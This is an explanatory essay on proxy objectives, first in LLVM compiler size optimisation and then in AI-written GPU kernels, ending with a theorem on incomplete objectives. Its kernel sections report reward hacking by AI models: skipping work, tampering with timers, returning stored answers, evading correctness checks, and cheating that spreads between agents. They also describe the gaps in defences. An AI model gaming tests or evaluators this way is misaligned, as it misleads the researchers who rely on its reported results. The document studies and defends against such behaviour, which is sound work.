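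Even a partial search is slow. For *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization* (2023), Cummins, Seeker and colleagues compiled each training function an average of 37,424 times with different sequences, which took 9,016 days of processor time. They then trained a language model on the best sequences to suggest one for a new function without compiling anything. On 100,000 unseen functions, its suggestions left 3.0% fewer instructions than -Oz, while a fresh search left 5.0% fewer. The search found nothing better than -Oz for 93% of the functions.

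### From IR instructions to a program that fits

The instructions counted in these results are in LLVM's intermediate representation (IR), not in the finished program. Someone with 64 kilobytes of memory needs a working program that fits, and the size of the finished program is a good measure of whether it fits. But a researcher who compiles a function thousands of times wants a measure that is quicker to obtain. The size of the object file, before linking, is quicker, and the number of IR instructions left after the passes finish is quicker still. The IR instruction count is a proxy for object file size, which is a proxy for the size of the finished program, which is a proxy for what the user needs.

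An IR instruction has no fixed size in machine code. The table gives typical results for four single IR instructions on a 64-bit x86 processor.

| IR instruction | Machine instructions |
|---|---|
| Work out the address of one reading in a list | None, if the load that follows can do the sum itself |
| Load the reading | 1 |
| Add two 128-bit numbers | 2, one for each half |
| Copy 20 bytes | 6, if the compiler uses three loads and three stores |

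Four IR instructions become nine machine instructions. A pass that removes either the address calculation or the copy lowers the IR count by one, but removing the address calculation may save no bytes, while removing the copy saves about 20. The results also differ between processors. The method in *Energy Transparency for Deeply Embedded Programs* (2016), which links each IR instruction to the machine instructions produced from it, has to be adjusted for every new processor architecture.

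Measuring the size of object files avoids this problem but doesn't account for what happens when the linker joins them. Meta's global outliner sometimes makes one module larger so that the linker can make the whole app smaller, and a reward based on object file size would penalise this. It would also favour library calls that shrink one object file but enlarge the finished program, which may be a problem with -Oz in the Linux kernel.

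### How well the count tracks size

Cummins and colleagues called the IR count an "(imperfect) proxy for binary size" but gave no figure for how imperfect it was. They chose to optimise for size partly because it made training data easier to collect. *GRACE* (2025), which describes another system for choosing passes, defends the count as stable and reproducible. The same passes applied to the same program do give the same count on any machine, but that count can still be a poor guide to size in bytes.

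The best evidence comes from de Azevedo and colleagues, who tested three ways of removing repeated code on 2,007 programs and recorded both measures. The table shows average changes relative to -Os.

| Technique | IR instructions | Machine code | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging repeated computations | −0.24% | +0.11% | +0.06% |
| Merging similar functions | −0.35% | +0.39% | +0.25% |
| LLVM's IR outliner | −0.65% | −0.19% | −0.09% |

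Two of the three techniques lowered the IR count but made the machine code larger. The third reduced both, but the IR count overstated the saving more than threefold. One likely reason is that a function call is one IR instruction no matter how many values it passes, while the machine code may need a separate instruction to put each value in place.

These averages are tiny because most programs did not change. The differences in individual programs were much larger. In 29 programs, de Azevedo and colleagues' own method cut the IR instruction count by 7.24%, but the machine code seems not to have shrunk. In 23 others, IR instructions fell by 9.96% and machine code by 8.39%.

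All three techniques add calls or merge code, and the IR count is probably least reliable for those changes. A pass that deletes unused code should reduce both the IR count and the program's actual size, so a program whose IR count falls by half has almost certainly become smaller. An improvement of a few per cent over -Oz may not mean a smaller program, and most of the published gains are of that size.

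Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Large Language Model Compiler*, switched to measuring the size of the code and data in the object file. Their larger model's suggestions made the files 4.88% smaller on average than -Oz did, but 12% of the files were larger. Compiling each program both ways and keeping the smaller file raised the average saving to 5.26%. This safeguard requires one extra compilation, and it works because they measured bytes, whereas someone who compared IR counts could keep the larger file by mistake.

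### Two models rewarded for fewer IR instructions

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025) returned to the IR count in *Compiler-R1*, which trained language models to choose passes by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each answer. The model receives 56 statistics about a program, such as its number of branches, and proposes a sequence of passes. It can then use one tool to compare the resulting IR count with that of -Oz, and another to search for a better sequence if the proposal fails.

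The reward is a weighted sum of two scores. The first is 1.5 if the model follows the prescribed steps and 0 otherwise. The second is proportional to the share of IR instructions that the chosen passes remove from the unoptimised program. The best model left 8.46% fewer IR instructions than -Oz, averaged over seven collections of programs. The reduction was 22.44% on one collection, a set of scientific programs, and averaged 6.1% on the other six.

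Pan and colleagues measured how long the model took to choose passes, about 26 seconds per program, but not how long the compiled programs took to run. They reported no sizes in bytes and no tests of the programs' output. Their result is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to reduce the IR count, but weaker evidence that it makes programs smaller.

The score for following the steps was also a proxy for sensible tool use. The middle-sized model followed the full procedure on only 46% of test programs, compared with 83% for the smallest model. But it removed more instructions, 5.12% against 3.87%, partly because it sometimes skipped the first check and went straight to the search tool.

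*AwareCompiler* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from largely the same group, added a store of knowledge about which passes work well together. Its reward has three parts: one for the right format, one for a valid sequence that passes a compilation test, and one for the reduction in IR instructions. The best model removed 30.03% of the instructions in unoptimised programs, compared with 29.98% for -Oz. The two larger models did slightly worse than -Oz. All three did better than general-purpose models without this training, the best of which removed 26.96%.

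When Lin and colleagues dropped the format score from the reward, the reduction fell to 8.02%, compared with 12.50% when they dropped the score for removing instructions. The format score may have mattered so much because a model can't shrink anything without producing a usable answer.

Lin and colleagues suggest that smaller code often runs faster, but they did not measure running time. On two of the seven collections, -O1 left fewer IR instructions than the baseline, -Oz. Without sizes in bytes, we can't tell whether -Oz did badly on those programs or produced smaller machine code from more IR instructions.

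None of this is reward hacking, because the IR instructions really do disappear. If the finished program fails to shrink, that is proxy breakdown.

### Pass orders that break programs

A model that only chooses passes seems safe, because LLVM runs the passes and each one is supposed to preserve the program's behaviour. Cummins and colleagues relied on this in 2023. As a training exercise, they also had their model write the optimised code itself. About 10% of what it wrote for the test functions did not compile, but none of the model's code went into the finished program.

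Compilers have bugs, and an unusual order of passes can expose them. For the 2024 model, Cummins and colleagues collected the 1.7 million different pass sequences that had produced the smallest files in their search. They tried each one on 164 small C++ programs that came with tests, and compiled the tests separately at -O2 so that a faulty sequence could not break them. Nearly 168,000 sequences, or 9.85%, made the compiler fail or a program crash.

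That figure overstates the danger to any one program, because a single failure among the 164 was enough to reject a sequence. It also includes compiler crashes, which a programmer would notice at once. Programs that compile but then run incorrectly are more worrying. A bug that deletes code a program needs makes the program smaller, so a search for small files will tend to favour the sequence that triggers it. The compilation test in AwareCompiler's reward would not catch such a bug. Cummins and colleagues could catch one, because they also compared the output of their final programs with that of -O2 builds.

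### Size and speed in one reward

POSET-RL, the system that Jain and colleagues built in 2022, takes speed into account from the start. It builds a sequence from 34 short groups of passes and receives a reward after adding each group:

R = 10 × (size before − size after) ÷ original size + 5 × (throughput after − throughput before) ÷ original throughput

Size is the size of the object file, and throughput is an estimate of how much work the code does in a given time. "Original" means the unoptimised program. With weights of 10 for size and 5 for throughput, saving 1% of the original size makes up for losing 2% of the original throughput. By comparison, -Os was meant to trade roughly 1% of throughput for each 1% of size, and -Oz had no limit on how much throughput could be lost.

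The weights can change which version of the temperature program wins. Suppose the unoptimised program takes 200 bytes and 12 milliseconds. Version A, at 100 bytes and 10 milliseconds, scores 5 for size and 1 for its 20% higher throughput, a total of 6. Version B, at 130 bytes and 6 milliseconds, scores 3.5 for size and 5 for doubling the throughput, a total of 8.5. B wins even though size has twice the weight. If the weight on throughput were 1 instead of 5, A would win by 5.2 to 4.5.

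Jain and colleagues then measured the size and running time of real programs on an x86 processor and compared them with -Oz.

| Test programs | Size | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC CPU 2017 | 6.19% smaller | 11.99% shorter |
| SPEC CPU 2006 | 4.38% smaller | 4.19% longer |
| MiBench, a set of programs for embedded devices | 1.87% smaller | 6.00% shorter |

On SPEC CPU 2017, -Oz was not on the trade-off frontier, at least on average, because other sequences produced code that was both smaller and faster. One program, leela, took 46% less time to run. Some of the speed that people gave up by choosing -Oz to save space therefore saved none. A slowdown under a size setting may be necessary to make the code smaller, but it can also mean that the optimiser has missed a better solution.

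The results for SPEC CPU 2006 look more like an ordinary trade-off, with programs about 4% smaller and 4% slower. The weights allow such an exchange, so POSET-RL may have worked as intended. But its speed estimates may also have been wrong. It does not run the programs during training but estimates their throughput with LLVM-MCA, a tool that predicts how quickly a processor will execute a stretch of machine code. LLVM-MCA does not model cache misses or wrongly predicted branches, both of which mattered in the Linux tests. The published averages do not separate the effect of the weights from errors in the estimate. Jain and colleagues did detect the slowdown, because they timed the finished programs.

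A weighted sum also can't guarantee that a program fits. The woman whose device has 110 bytes free needs version A, but POSET-RL's weights give a better score to B, which is 20 bytes too large for her. She could raise the weight on size until A scores better, but the right weight would differ for every program. A hard limit of 110 bytes would express her requirement directly. *MileStone* (Sadr and Alidoost Nia, 2026) describes a system that considers running time, size and energy use within constraints set by the user. It predicts these quantities with a neural network, so the finished program is still worth measuring to check that it meets the limit.

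### Tuning on measured running time

*AutoPass* (Li, Ren et al., 2026) optimises for speed and measures the programs' running times during the search. It uses an existing language model without further training. The system gives the model information about a program, including the compiler's notes on optimisations it considered but did not apply, and asks for changes to the -O3 sequence. It then compiles the program, runs it three times and keeps the new sequence only if the average time has fallen. It gives the model the measurements and asks for further changes, for three rounds in all.

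In one test, on a sorting program, the first proposal reduced the number of executed instructions by 2.3% but increased the running time by 0.77%. Misses in the fastest cache more than doubled, from about 0.96 million to 2.25 million. A system that rewarded fewer executed instructions would have kept this change. Given the timings, the model produced less aggressive proposals, and by the third round the program ran 2.8% faster than with -O3.

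Across five sets of test programs, AutoPass made programs an average of 4.3% faster than -O3 on an x86 processor and 11.7% faster on an Arm one. A safety rule raises these averages by restoring -O3 whenever the new version is slower. Without the rule, 6 of the 31 programs in one set ran slower on the x86 processor, though the average gain there was still 4.0%. Measured times also depend on the machine and the input, so a program tuned on one set of data may gain less on another.

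Li and colleagues do not report code size. On both processors, AutoPass unrolled more loops than -O3 did in over 90% of the programs in that set, and unrolling usually makes code longer. Li and colleagues attribute part of the gain on Arm to optimisations that -O3 often holds back to keep code small. A user with plenty of memory may welcome faster code even if it is larger, but on a device with little memory, the faster program might not fit.

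## AI models rewarded for fast GPU code

AutoPass uses a language model to choose the passes, but LLVM still rewrites the code. In other systems, the model writes the fast code itself. No compiler then guarantees that the new code does the same thing as the original, so tests are needed to check it.

Much of this work concerns GPUs, chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once and that companies use to train and run AI models. A GPU kernel is a program that performs one operation on such a chip, for example multiplying two large tables of numbers. Writing a fast kernel takes detailed knowledge of the chip, which few programmers have, so most rely on the ready-made kernels in PyTorch, a software library for AI.

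### Scoring a kernel

KernelBench, a popular set of test problems, began with 250 tasks. Each consists of a short PyTorch program, and the model has to write a kernel that gives the same results in less time. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5 on similar tasks and scored each kernel in three steps:

1. Compile the kernel. If this fails, the score is zero.
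2. Run the kernel and the PyTorch program on the same test inputs. If any result differs by 0.001 or more, the score is zero.
3. Run the kernel 100 times and divide the baseline's time by the kernel's median time to get the speedup.

If the baseline takes 6 milliseconds and the kernel takes 4, the speedup is 1.5. Speed is the objective and correctness is a hard constraint, but correctness is enforced only on the test inputs, as with the test oracles that debloaters use. Speed is also harder to measure than program length, because the timer runs on the same machine as the kernel and the kernel's code may be able to interfere with it. A kernel can therefore show a false speedup by skipping the work or by doing work that the timer doesn't record.

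### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that writes kernels in CUDA, the platform for programming Nvidia's GPUs. Language models propose four kernels at a time. The system tests and times them, then gives the models up to five working kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and prompts them for better ones. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speedups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another.

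Outsiders could not confirm Sakana's figures. In a revised report, Lange and colleagues credit a Twitter user, main_horse, with helping to discover that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". The exploit let the system avoid the correctness check in a small percentage of cases. In a statement quoted in the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said this happened in "a number of cases". Sakana tightened the evaluation code, and the revised report's summary no longer mentions the 381× and 147× speedups.

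A small percentage of kernels that skip the work but seem correct is enough to distort such a search, because it keeps the fastest ones, and a kernel that skips the work can easily be faster than one that does it. The median speedup over all 250 tasks is 1.34 both on Sakana's original project page and in the revised report. A few extreme results make the headlines but hardly change a median.

A very large speedup can also be real. The revised report still claims a speedup of at least 50 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, a square table with zeros everywhere except along one diagonal. Multiplying two ordinary 1,000-by-1,000 tables takes a billion multiplications. If one is diagonal, a kernel can skip the zeros and use only a million.

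In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana returned to the problem in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, far better than the published results of Kevin-32B, a model trained specifically to write CUDA code. But much of the gain came from flaws in the tasks, and some kernels had achieved false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Without the flawed tasks, the average fell to 1.49 times.

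METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already identified about 40 problematic tasks in KernelBench. In some, the correct results are all tiny. If they lie between 0 and 0.0005 and the checker allows errors below 0.001, a kernel can pass by returning only zeros.

Other tasks include steps that have no effect on the result. Lange, Sun and colleagues also count removing these steps as cheating. However, a kernel that leaves out a truly redundant step is correct for every input, and the time it saves is real. The task is a poor proxy for useful work, so this is closer to proxy breakdown than to exploited measurement. Fixing this requires replacing the task, since a better timer wouldn't help.

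### Correct answers without a useful kernel

Tehrani and colleagues observed six kinds of hack.

| Kind of hack | What the submitted code does |
|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch's ready-made operation |
| Identity kernel | Has PyTorch do the work, then copies the result with a custom kernel |
| No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zero or multiply by one |
| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and discards its result |
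| Ghost optimisation | Includes an optimised branch that never runs |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel but never calls it |

All six can return the right answers, so comparing outputs can't catch them. None of them needs to be fast either, because of how the reward works. A correct kernel with speedup *s* earns

reward = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.8 − *s*))

and an incorrect one earns nothing. Code that hands the work to PyTorch and matches the baseline's speed earns 0.55. Before the extra training, GPT-5 wrote a correct kernel on 43.7% of its first attempts, and the correct ones ran at about 0.73 times the baseline's speed. A kernel that slow earns 0.48, so a genuine attempt was worth only about 0.21 on average. Without further checks, leaving the work to PyTorch would have paid more than twice as much.

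*KernelBench v0.1*, from the benchmark's developers at Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes some of the same behaviour. It lists code that calls existing operations, code that includes a real kernel but never uses it, and kernels that do nothing but pass because the checker reads the answer from reused memory.

### Hidden work and stored answers

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia benchmark of 235 problems drawn from 124 AI models. The team had AI agents work on the problems and rejected 589 of their submissions, or 14.5%, for reward hacking.

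| Kind of hack | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altering the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work where the timer does not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a stored result | 67 | 1.6% |
| All others | 29 | 0.7% |

These figures cover only what the checks caught, and some of the rejected code may have been legitimate. The largest category, reduced precision, is also the least clear-cut. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, and a GPU can usually process it faster, but it holds about three significant digits instead of seven. Many users would accept that trade-off. It becomes a hack when the code converts the result back to 32 bits and returns it as a full-precision answer. Nvidia's researchers allow lower precision on some problems if the results stay within tight limits.

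Returning stored results produced the largest false speedups. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that worked on a kernel for AI models that send each piece of input through only a few of their parts. In early runs, the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000 times. The test program kept its input at the same place in memory each time it ran the agents' code, so the code could recognise the input and return the answer it had stored the first time. The researchers banned such shortcuts, and the final kernel was 93 times as fast as the PyTorch version.

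Independent measurements support most of that gain. The researchers report that the kernel is 1.97 times as fast as the one in FlashInfer, a specialist library, while the organisers of a kernel-writing contest measured it at 1.71 times as fast.

The same researchers report a legitimate speedup of 1,101 times for a different kernel, which picks the 2,048 highest-scoring entries from a list. In 69 of the 128 test cases, no list had more than 2,048 entries, so every entry qualified and scoring was unnecessary, but the PyTorch program calculated the scores anyway. Reviewers therefore can't identify a hack from the size of the speedup alone.

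### Lazy optimisation

A kernel can also be correct and fairly timed but still of little use. Suppose an operation takes 10 milliseconds, 9 for a matrix multiplication and 1 for two simple steps after it. A model writes a kernel that does the simple steps in half the time and leaves the multiplication to PyTorch. The speedup for the whole operation is 1.05, and even removing the simple steps would raise it only to 1.11. Halving only the multiplication time would give 1.82.

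*Dr. Kernel* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of training models to write kernels, calls this lazy optimisation. The code does the required work and the timer reads correctly, so the model isn't exploiting the measurement, and even a perfect hack detector wouldn't flag it.

A model can learn to stick to easy work because it is safe. The reward that Tehrani and colleagues used gives 0.56 for the easy kernel, 0.73 for the ambitious one and nothing for a failed attempt. The ambitious kernel has the higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than about three-quarters of the time.

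Tehrani and colleagues' results fit this pattern but don't prove it. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the share that beat PyTorch's own compiler rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. Among correct kernels, the proportion that beat the compiler fell from 34% to 28%. The researchers attribute this to a reward that did not strongly favour speed, and to the trained model solving harder problems, on which large speedups are less likely.

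Nvidia's benchmark makes lazy work easier to recognise by comparing each kernel's speed with the hardware's limit. A GPU can do only so many calculations and move only so much data per second, so each operation has a minimum time. A kernel scores 0.5 for matching the baseline and 1 for reaching that minimum. If the minimum in the example is 4 milliseconds, the lazy kernel scores 0.52 and the ambitious one 0.80. Lin, Modi and colleagues found that a kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum.

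### Defences and their gaps

Nvidia's test program copies the inputs to a new place in memory before every timed run, so that a kernel can't reuse old answers by recognising where the inputs are stored. A kernel could still recognise the numbers themselves, and the researchers rely on a language model to spot such subtler tricks. The program also clears the GPU's cache before each run, so that a kernel can't benefit from data left over from the previous one. This makes the timings more consistent but not always more realistic, since in a working AI model the previous kernel may have just put the data in the cache.

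They also banned parallel queues, where some agents had hidden work, although a few legitimate kernels would run faster with them. Together, the checks rejected 14.5% of submissions. The published results don't separate the effect of each defence, and nobody measured how many hacks got through.

Tehrani and colleagues used reachability analysis, which follows every reference to other code from the program's entry point. If it never reaches a custom kernel, the reward is zero. This catches kernels that are written but never called, and submissions that only call PyTorch. It doesn't catch a kernel that adds zero, and because it doesn't run the code, it can accept an optimised branch that never runs. An unmodified GPT-5 then reviews the submissions that pass, using a list of known hacks, and can report new kinds. Tehrani and colleagues don't report how many hacks either check stopped. A judge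 so closely related to the model being trained may miss the same hacks.

Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana provide some evidence on the accuracy of such judges. They tuned language models to detect three kinds of ordinary error in kernels. On small sets with equal numbers of good and bad kernels, the models were right 82% of the time about compilation, 80% about memory access and 73% about numerical results. This accuracy is useful for deciding which kernels to test first, because a mistake wastes only some computing time.

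A judge with 80% accuracy would be much less useful against reward hacking. If 145 of 1,000 kernels are hacks, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the hacks and 80% of the legitimate kernels, it rejects 171 legitimate kernels and lets 29 hacks through. A search that then picks the fastest remaining kernel may well pick a hack.

Researchers can check a reported time against the hardware limit without reading the code. In one of Nvidia's examples, an operation has to move about 126 megabytes, which takes at least 0.016 milliseconds, and its calculations take at least 0.06 milliseconds. If the reported time is 0.01 milliseconds, the kernel skipped some of the work, the timer missed some of it or the estimate is wrong, so the researchers investigate. But if a good kernel takes 0.2 milliseconds, a false report of 0.1 passes the check because it is still above the limit. The limit is also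 calculated as if all the work were necessary, so a kernel with a legitimate shortcut, like the one for short lists, could beat it.

Designers can also make false speedups less rewarding. The formula that Tehrani and colleagues used flattens out as the speedup grows.

| Speedup | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

Under the flatter reward, a false 1,000x speedup earns hardly more than a real 5x speedup, so one absurd result can't dominate training. But a false 5x speedup still earns nearly the full reward, and a model gains almost nothing by raising a real kernel's speedup from 5x to 93x. Tehrani and colleagues did not test whether this reward reduced hacking.

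Some researchers inspect the fastest kernels first, since false speedups tend to be among them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) describes a comparison with Sakana's published archive on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel marked as correct. If it was a hack or only called PyTorch, they moved on to the next fastest. At Nvidia, people review any kernel before it becomes a new baseline. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes a different check, in which researchers evaluate the code on realistic tasks withheld from the agent.

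### Cheating that spreads between agents

Large searches often involve many agents that read one another's work. In Nvidia's system, each new group of agents can build on every solution that passed the checks in earlier rounds, so later agents may copy a hack that gets through. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this effect with ordinary programming problems.

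Each problem came with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Agents had instructions not to bypass the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test. Vaid ran 17 experiments, with the designs and predictions fixed in advance. They included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked, and about 80% of these ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

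Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this.

Vaid then gave agents a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a further experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

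| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test.

Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Agents seem to treat the accepted label as permission, and a rejection removes that permission but leaves the code, which shows them how to pass the test. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% if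 it was marked as accepted.

The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%.

Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents gave no warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

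Cheating rates may be lower for GPU kernels, because an agent can usually earn some reward honestly, whereas no correct solution could pass in Vaid's problems. Even so, the study casts doubt on defences that consist only of instructions. Luo and colleagues responded to the stored answers by adding rules to every agent's prompt, but didn't measure how well this worked. Vaid's agents also had clear rules, and most broke them after seeing an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

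### Known loopholes and new ones

Many of these failures look like ordinary, fixable bugs. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from other benchmarks for AI agents and found that leading models could hack 323 of them, or 16%, from the task description alone. It proposes an automated way to build stronger checks instead of patching each task by hand. Kernel-writing systems also produce real gains once the hacks are removed. Makora, the company behind the GPT-5 experiment, reports that its full system beat PyTorch's compiler on 72.9% of problems.

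The succession of incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems that models keep finding new hacks. Luo and colleagues reported the stored-answer hack in August 2026, but Nvidia's researchers had described the same kind of hack, and a defence against it, in March. The test program Luo and colleagues used didn't have that defence.

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) argues that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways and may cheat more severely when easier paths are blocked. He writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI. Some submissions to Nvidia's benchmark fit his account. They contained precompiled machine code, which bypassed any review of the source code. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, reports several exploits in live competitions with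 public evaluation code, including some with physically impossible scores, and describes cheat-proofing as an unsolved problem.

False timings look easier to prevent than false answers. Evaluators can stop the kernel from tampering with the timer, and they can reject claimed speeds beyond the hardware's limit. But tests can cover only some of the possible inputs, and someone still has to judge whether a kernel does meaningful work.

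Searching through more kernels makes any remaining flaw in the tests more dangerous. If one kernel in 10,000 exploits such a flaw, a search through 100 kernels has about a 1% chance of finding one that does. A search through 30,000, roughly the number in Sakana's archive, has a 95% chance, and if that kernel is also the fastest, the search will select it.

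## A theorem about objectives that leave things out

Better tests and timers can expose a fake GPU kernel, but they can't protect a property that the score leaves out. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically and proves when it occurs.

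### The model

In the model, the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes. People always prefer more of every attribute. Each has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The attributes draw on shared resources, so once those are used up, one attribute can rise only if another falls.

People give an optimiser an objective that includes fewer than L of the attributes and increases as any of those attributes increases. The optimiser then changes the world gradually until the objective is as high as the resources allow. It measures the included attributes perfectly, so the theorem doesn't depend on statistical error in proxies.

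Theorem 1 states that if this process settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. To prove this, suppose one unmentioned attribute were above its floor. The optimiser could lower it a little without affecting the objective and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute. This would raise the score, so the state could not have been final.

This argument holds for any search method, provided that lowering an attribute always frees resources and the optimiser takes every gain, however small. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the final state may not be bad, since an attribute's minimum can be high enough to be acceptable.

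### Four attributes of a video site

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They value the sum of these four attributes. The resources used equal the sum of the attributes' squares, which can be at most 100. Each increase in an attribute therefore uses more resources than the last. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13.

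Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers might put only revenue and engagement in the objective. Suppose every attribute has a floor of zero and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue. The floor and the starting values are made up.

| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 15 |
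| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Revenue maximised | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Revenue and engagement maximised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| All but well-being maximised | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |

Optimising one or two attributes leaves the designers worse off than at the start, but optimising three leaves them better off, even though well-being still falls to zero. An incomplete objective can therefore improve things, depending on how much it covers and how good the situation was before.

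The true total rises before it falls. The start uses only 87 of the 100 units, so the optimiser can raise revenue and engagement to 2.7 each without reducing anything else, which lifts the total to 18.5. If it then takes resources from diversity and well-being until all four attributes are at 5, the total climbs to 20, then begins to fall. With revenue and engagement at 7 and the others at 1, the total is still 16, although the objective has reached 99% of its maximum. The total drops below its starting value only as the objective gains its last 1%. For much of the way, anyone who compared the objective with the true total would have seen both rise.

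### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective eventually pushes people's utility below any given level. First, for every level of utility, the set of achievable states that people would rate at or above it must be compact, which here means bounded. Loosely, if the optimiser changes the world far enough in any direction, the result must be either impossible or bad. Second, at least one attribute missing from the objective must have a low enough floor. If the first condition fails, the optimiser can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit while utility keeps returning to a certain level.

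Suppose an optimiser can swap one unit of an unmentioned attribute for one unit of a mentioned one any number of times. If people always value the two equally, the swaps never make them worse off. The first condition rules out such cases.

Suppose the first extra unit of the mentioned attribute is worth 1 to them, the next a half, the next a quarter and so on, while each unit lost from the other attribute is worth 1. The first swap breaks even. After ten swaps they have gained about 2 and lost 10, and after 100 they have still gained only about 2 but have lost 100. A floor ten units below the start would limit the net loss to about 8, but without one the loss can grow indefinitely.

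Diminishing returns of this kind are common, so the theorem is relevant in practice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility people gain per unit of resources spent on it. They prove that the first condition holds if every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows and some technical requirements are met. On the video site, a unit of resources adds about 0.5 to an attribute at 1 but only 0.07 to one at 7.

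They present the video site as a case that meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but the example can't produce an unlimited loss. Because −5 and 5 have the same square, pushing well-being below zero would use resources instead of freeing them. The optimiser would stop at zero even if the floor were lower.

### Compilers and the theorem

The objective of a compiler that minimises size includes only one attribute and leaves out speed and ease of debugging. The measured slowdowns from -Oz are moderate, whereas programs would be as slow as possible if Theorem 1 applied fully.

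The main reason is that making a program smaller doesn't always make it slower. Adding a delay makes a program both slower and larger, so minimising size gives no reason to add one. Slowing the smallest correct program further would save no bytes. Passes that delete unused code improve both size and speed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines a similar "benign" case, in which the goal still reaches its maximum although the proxy becomes less informative about it.

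Theorem 1 describes only the end of the process, after the optimiser has made every gain that requires no sacrifice. In some of the tests by Jain and colleagues, -Oz was off the trade-off frontier, so the code could still have been made smaller without becoming slower.

-Oz never gets near that end because its rules are fixed. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether Russell's claim is obvious when a system only has to bring its variables to plausible values, not maximise them. On the video site, stopping 1% short of the maximum was enough to avoid a net loss.

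A hard constraint instead limits how bad an omitted quantity can get. Under a 7-millisecond limit on running time, a thorough search for small code would tend to produce code that takes the full 7 milliseconds. Anyone who sets such a limit should therefore choose a value they would be content to get.

The debloater Chisel, which removed so much necessary code, fits the theorem much better than -Oz does. Nearly every deletion makes the program shorter, and only the tests limit what Chisel can delete.

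### Strong pay for measured work

Economists studied a similar problem long before AI researchers did. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to employment contracts, neither of which can specify the right behaviour for every situation.

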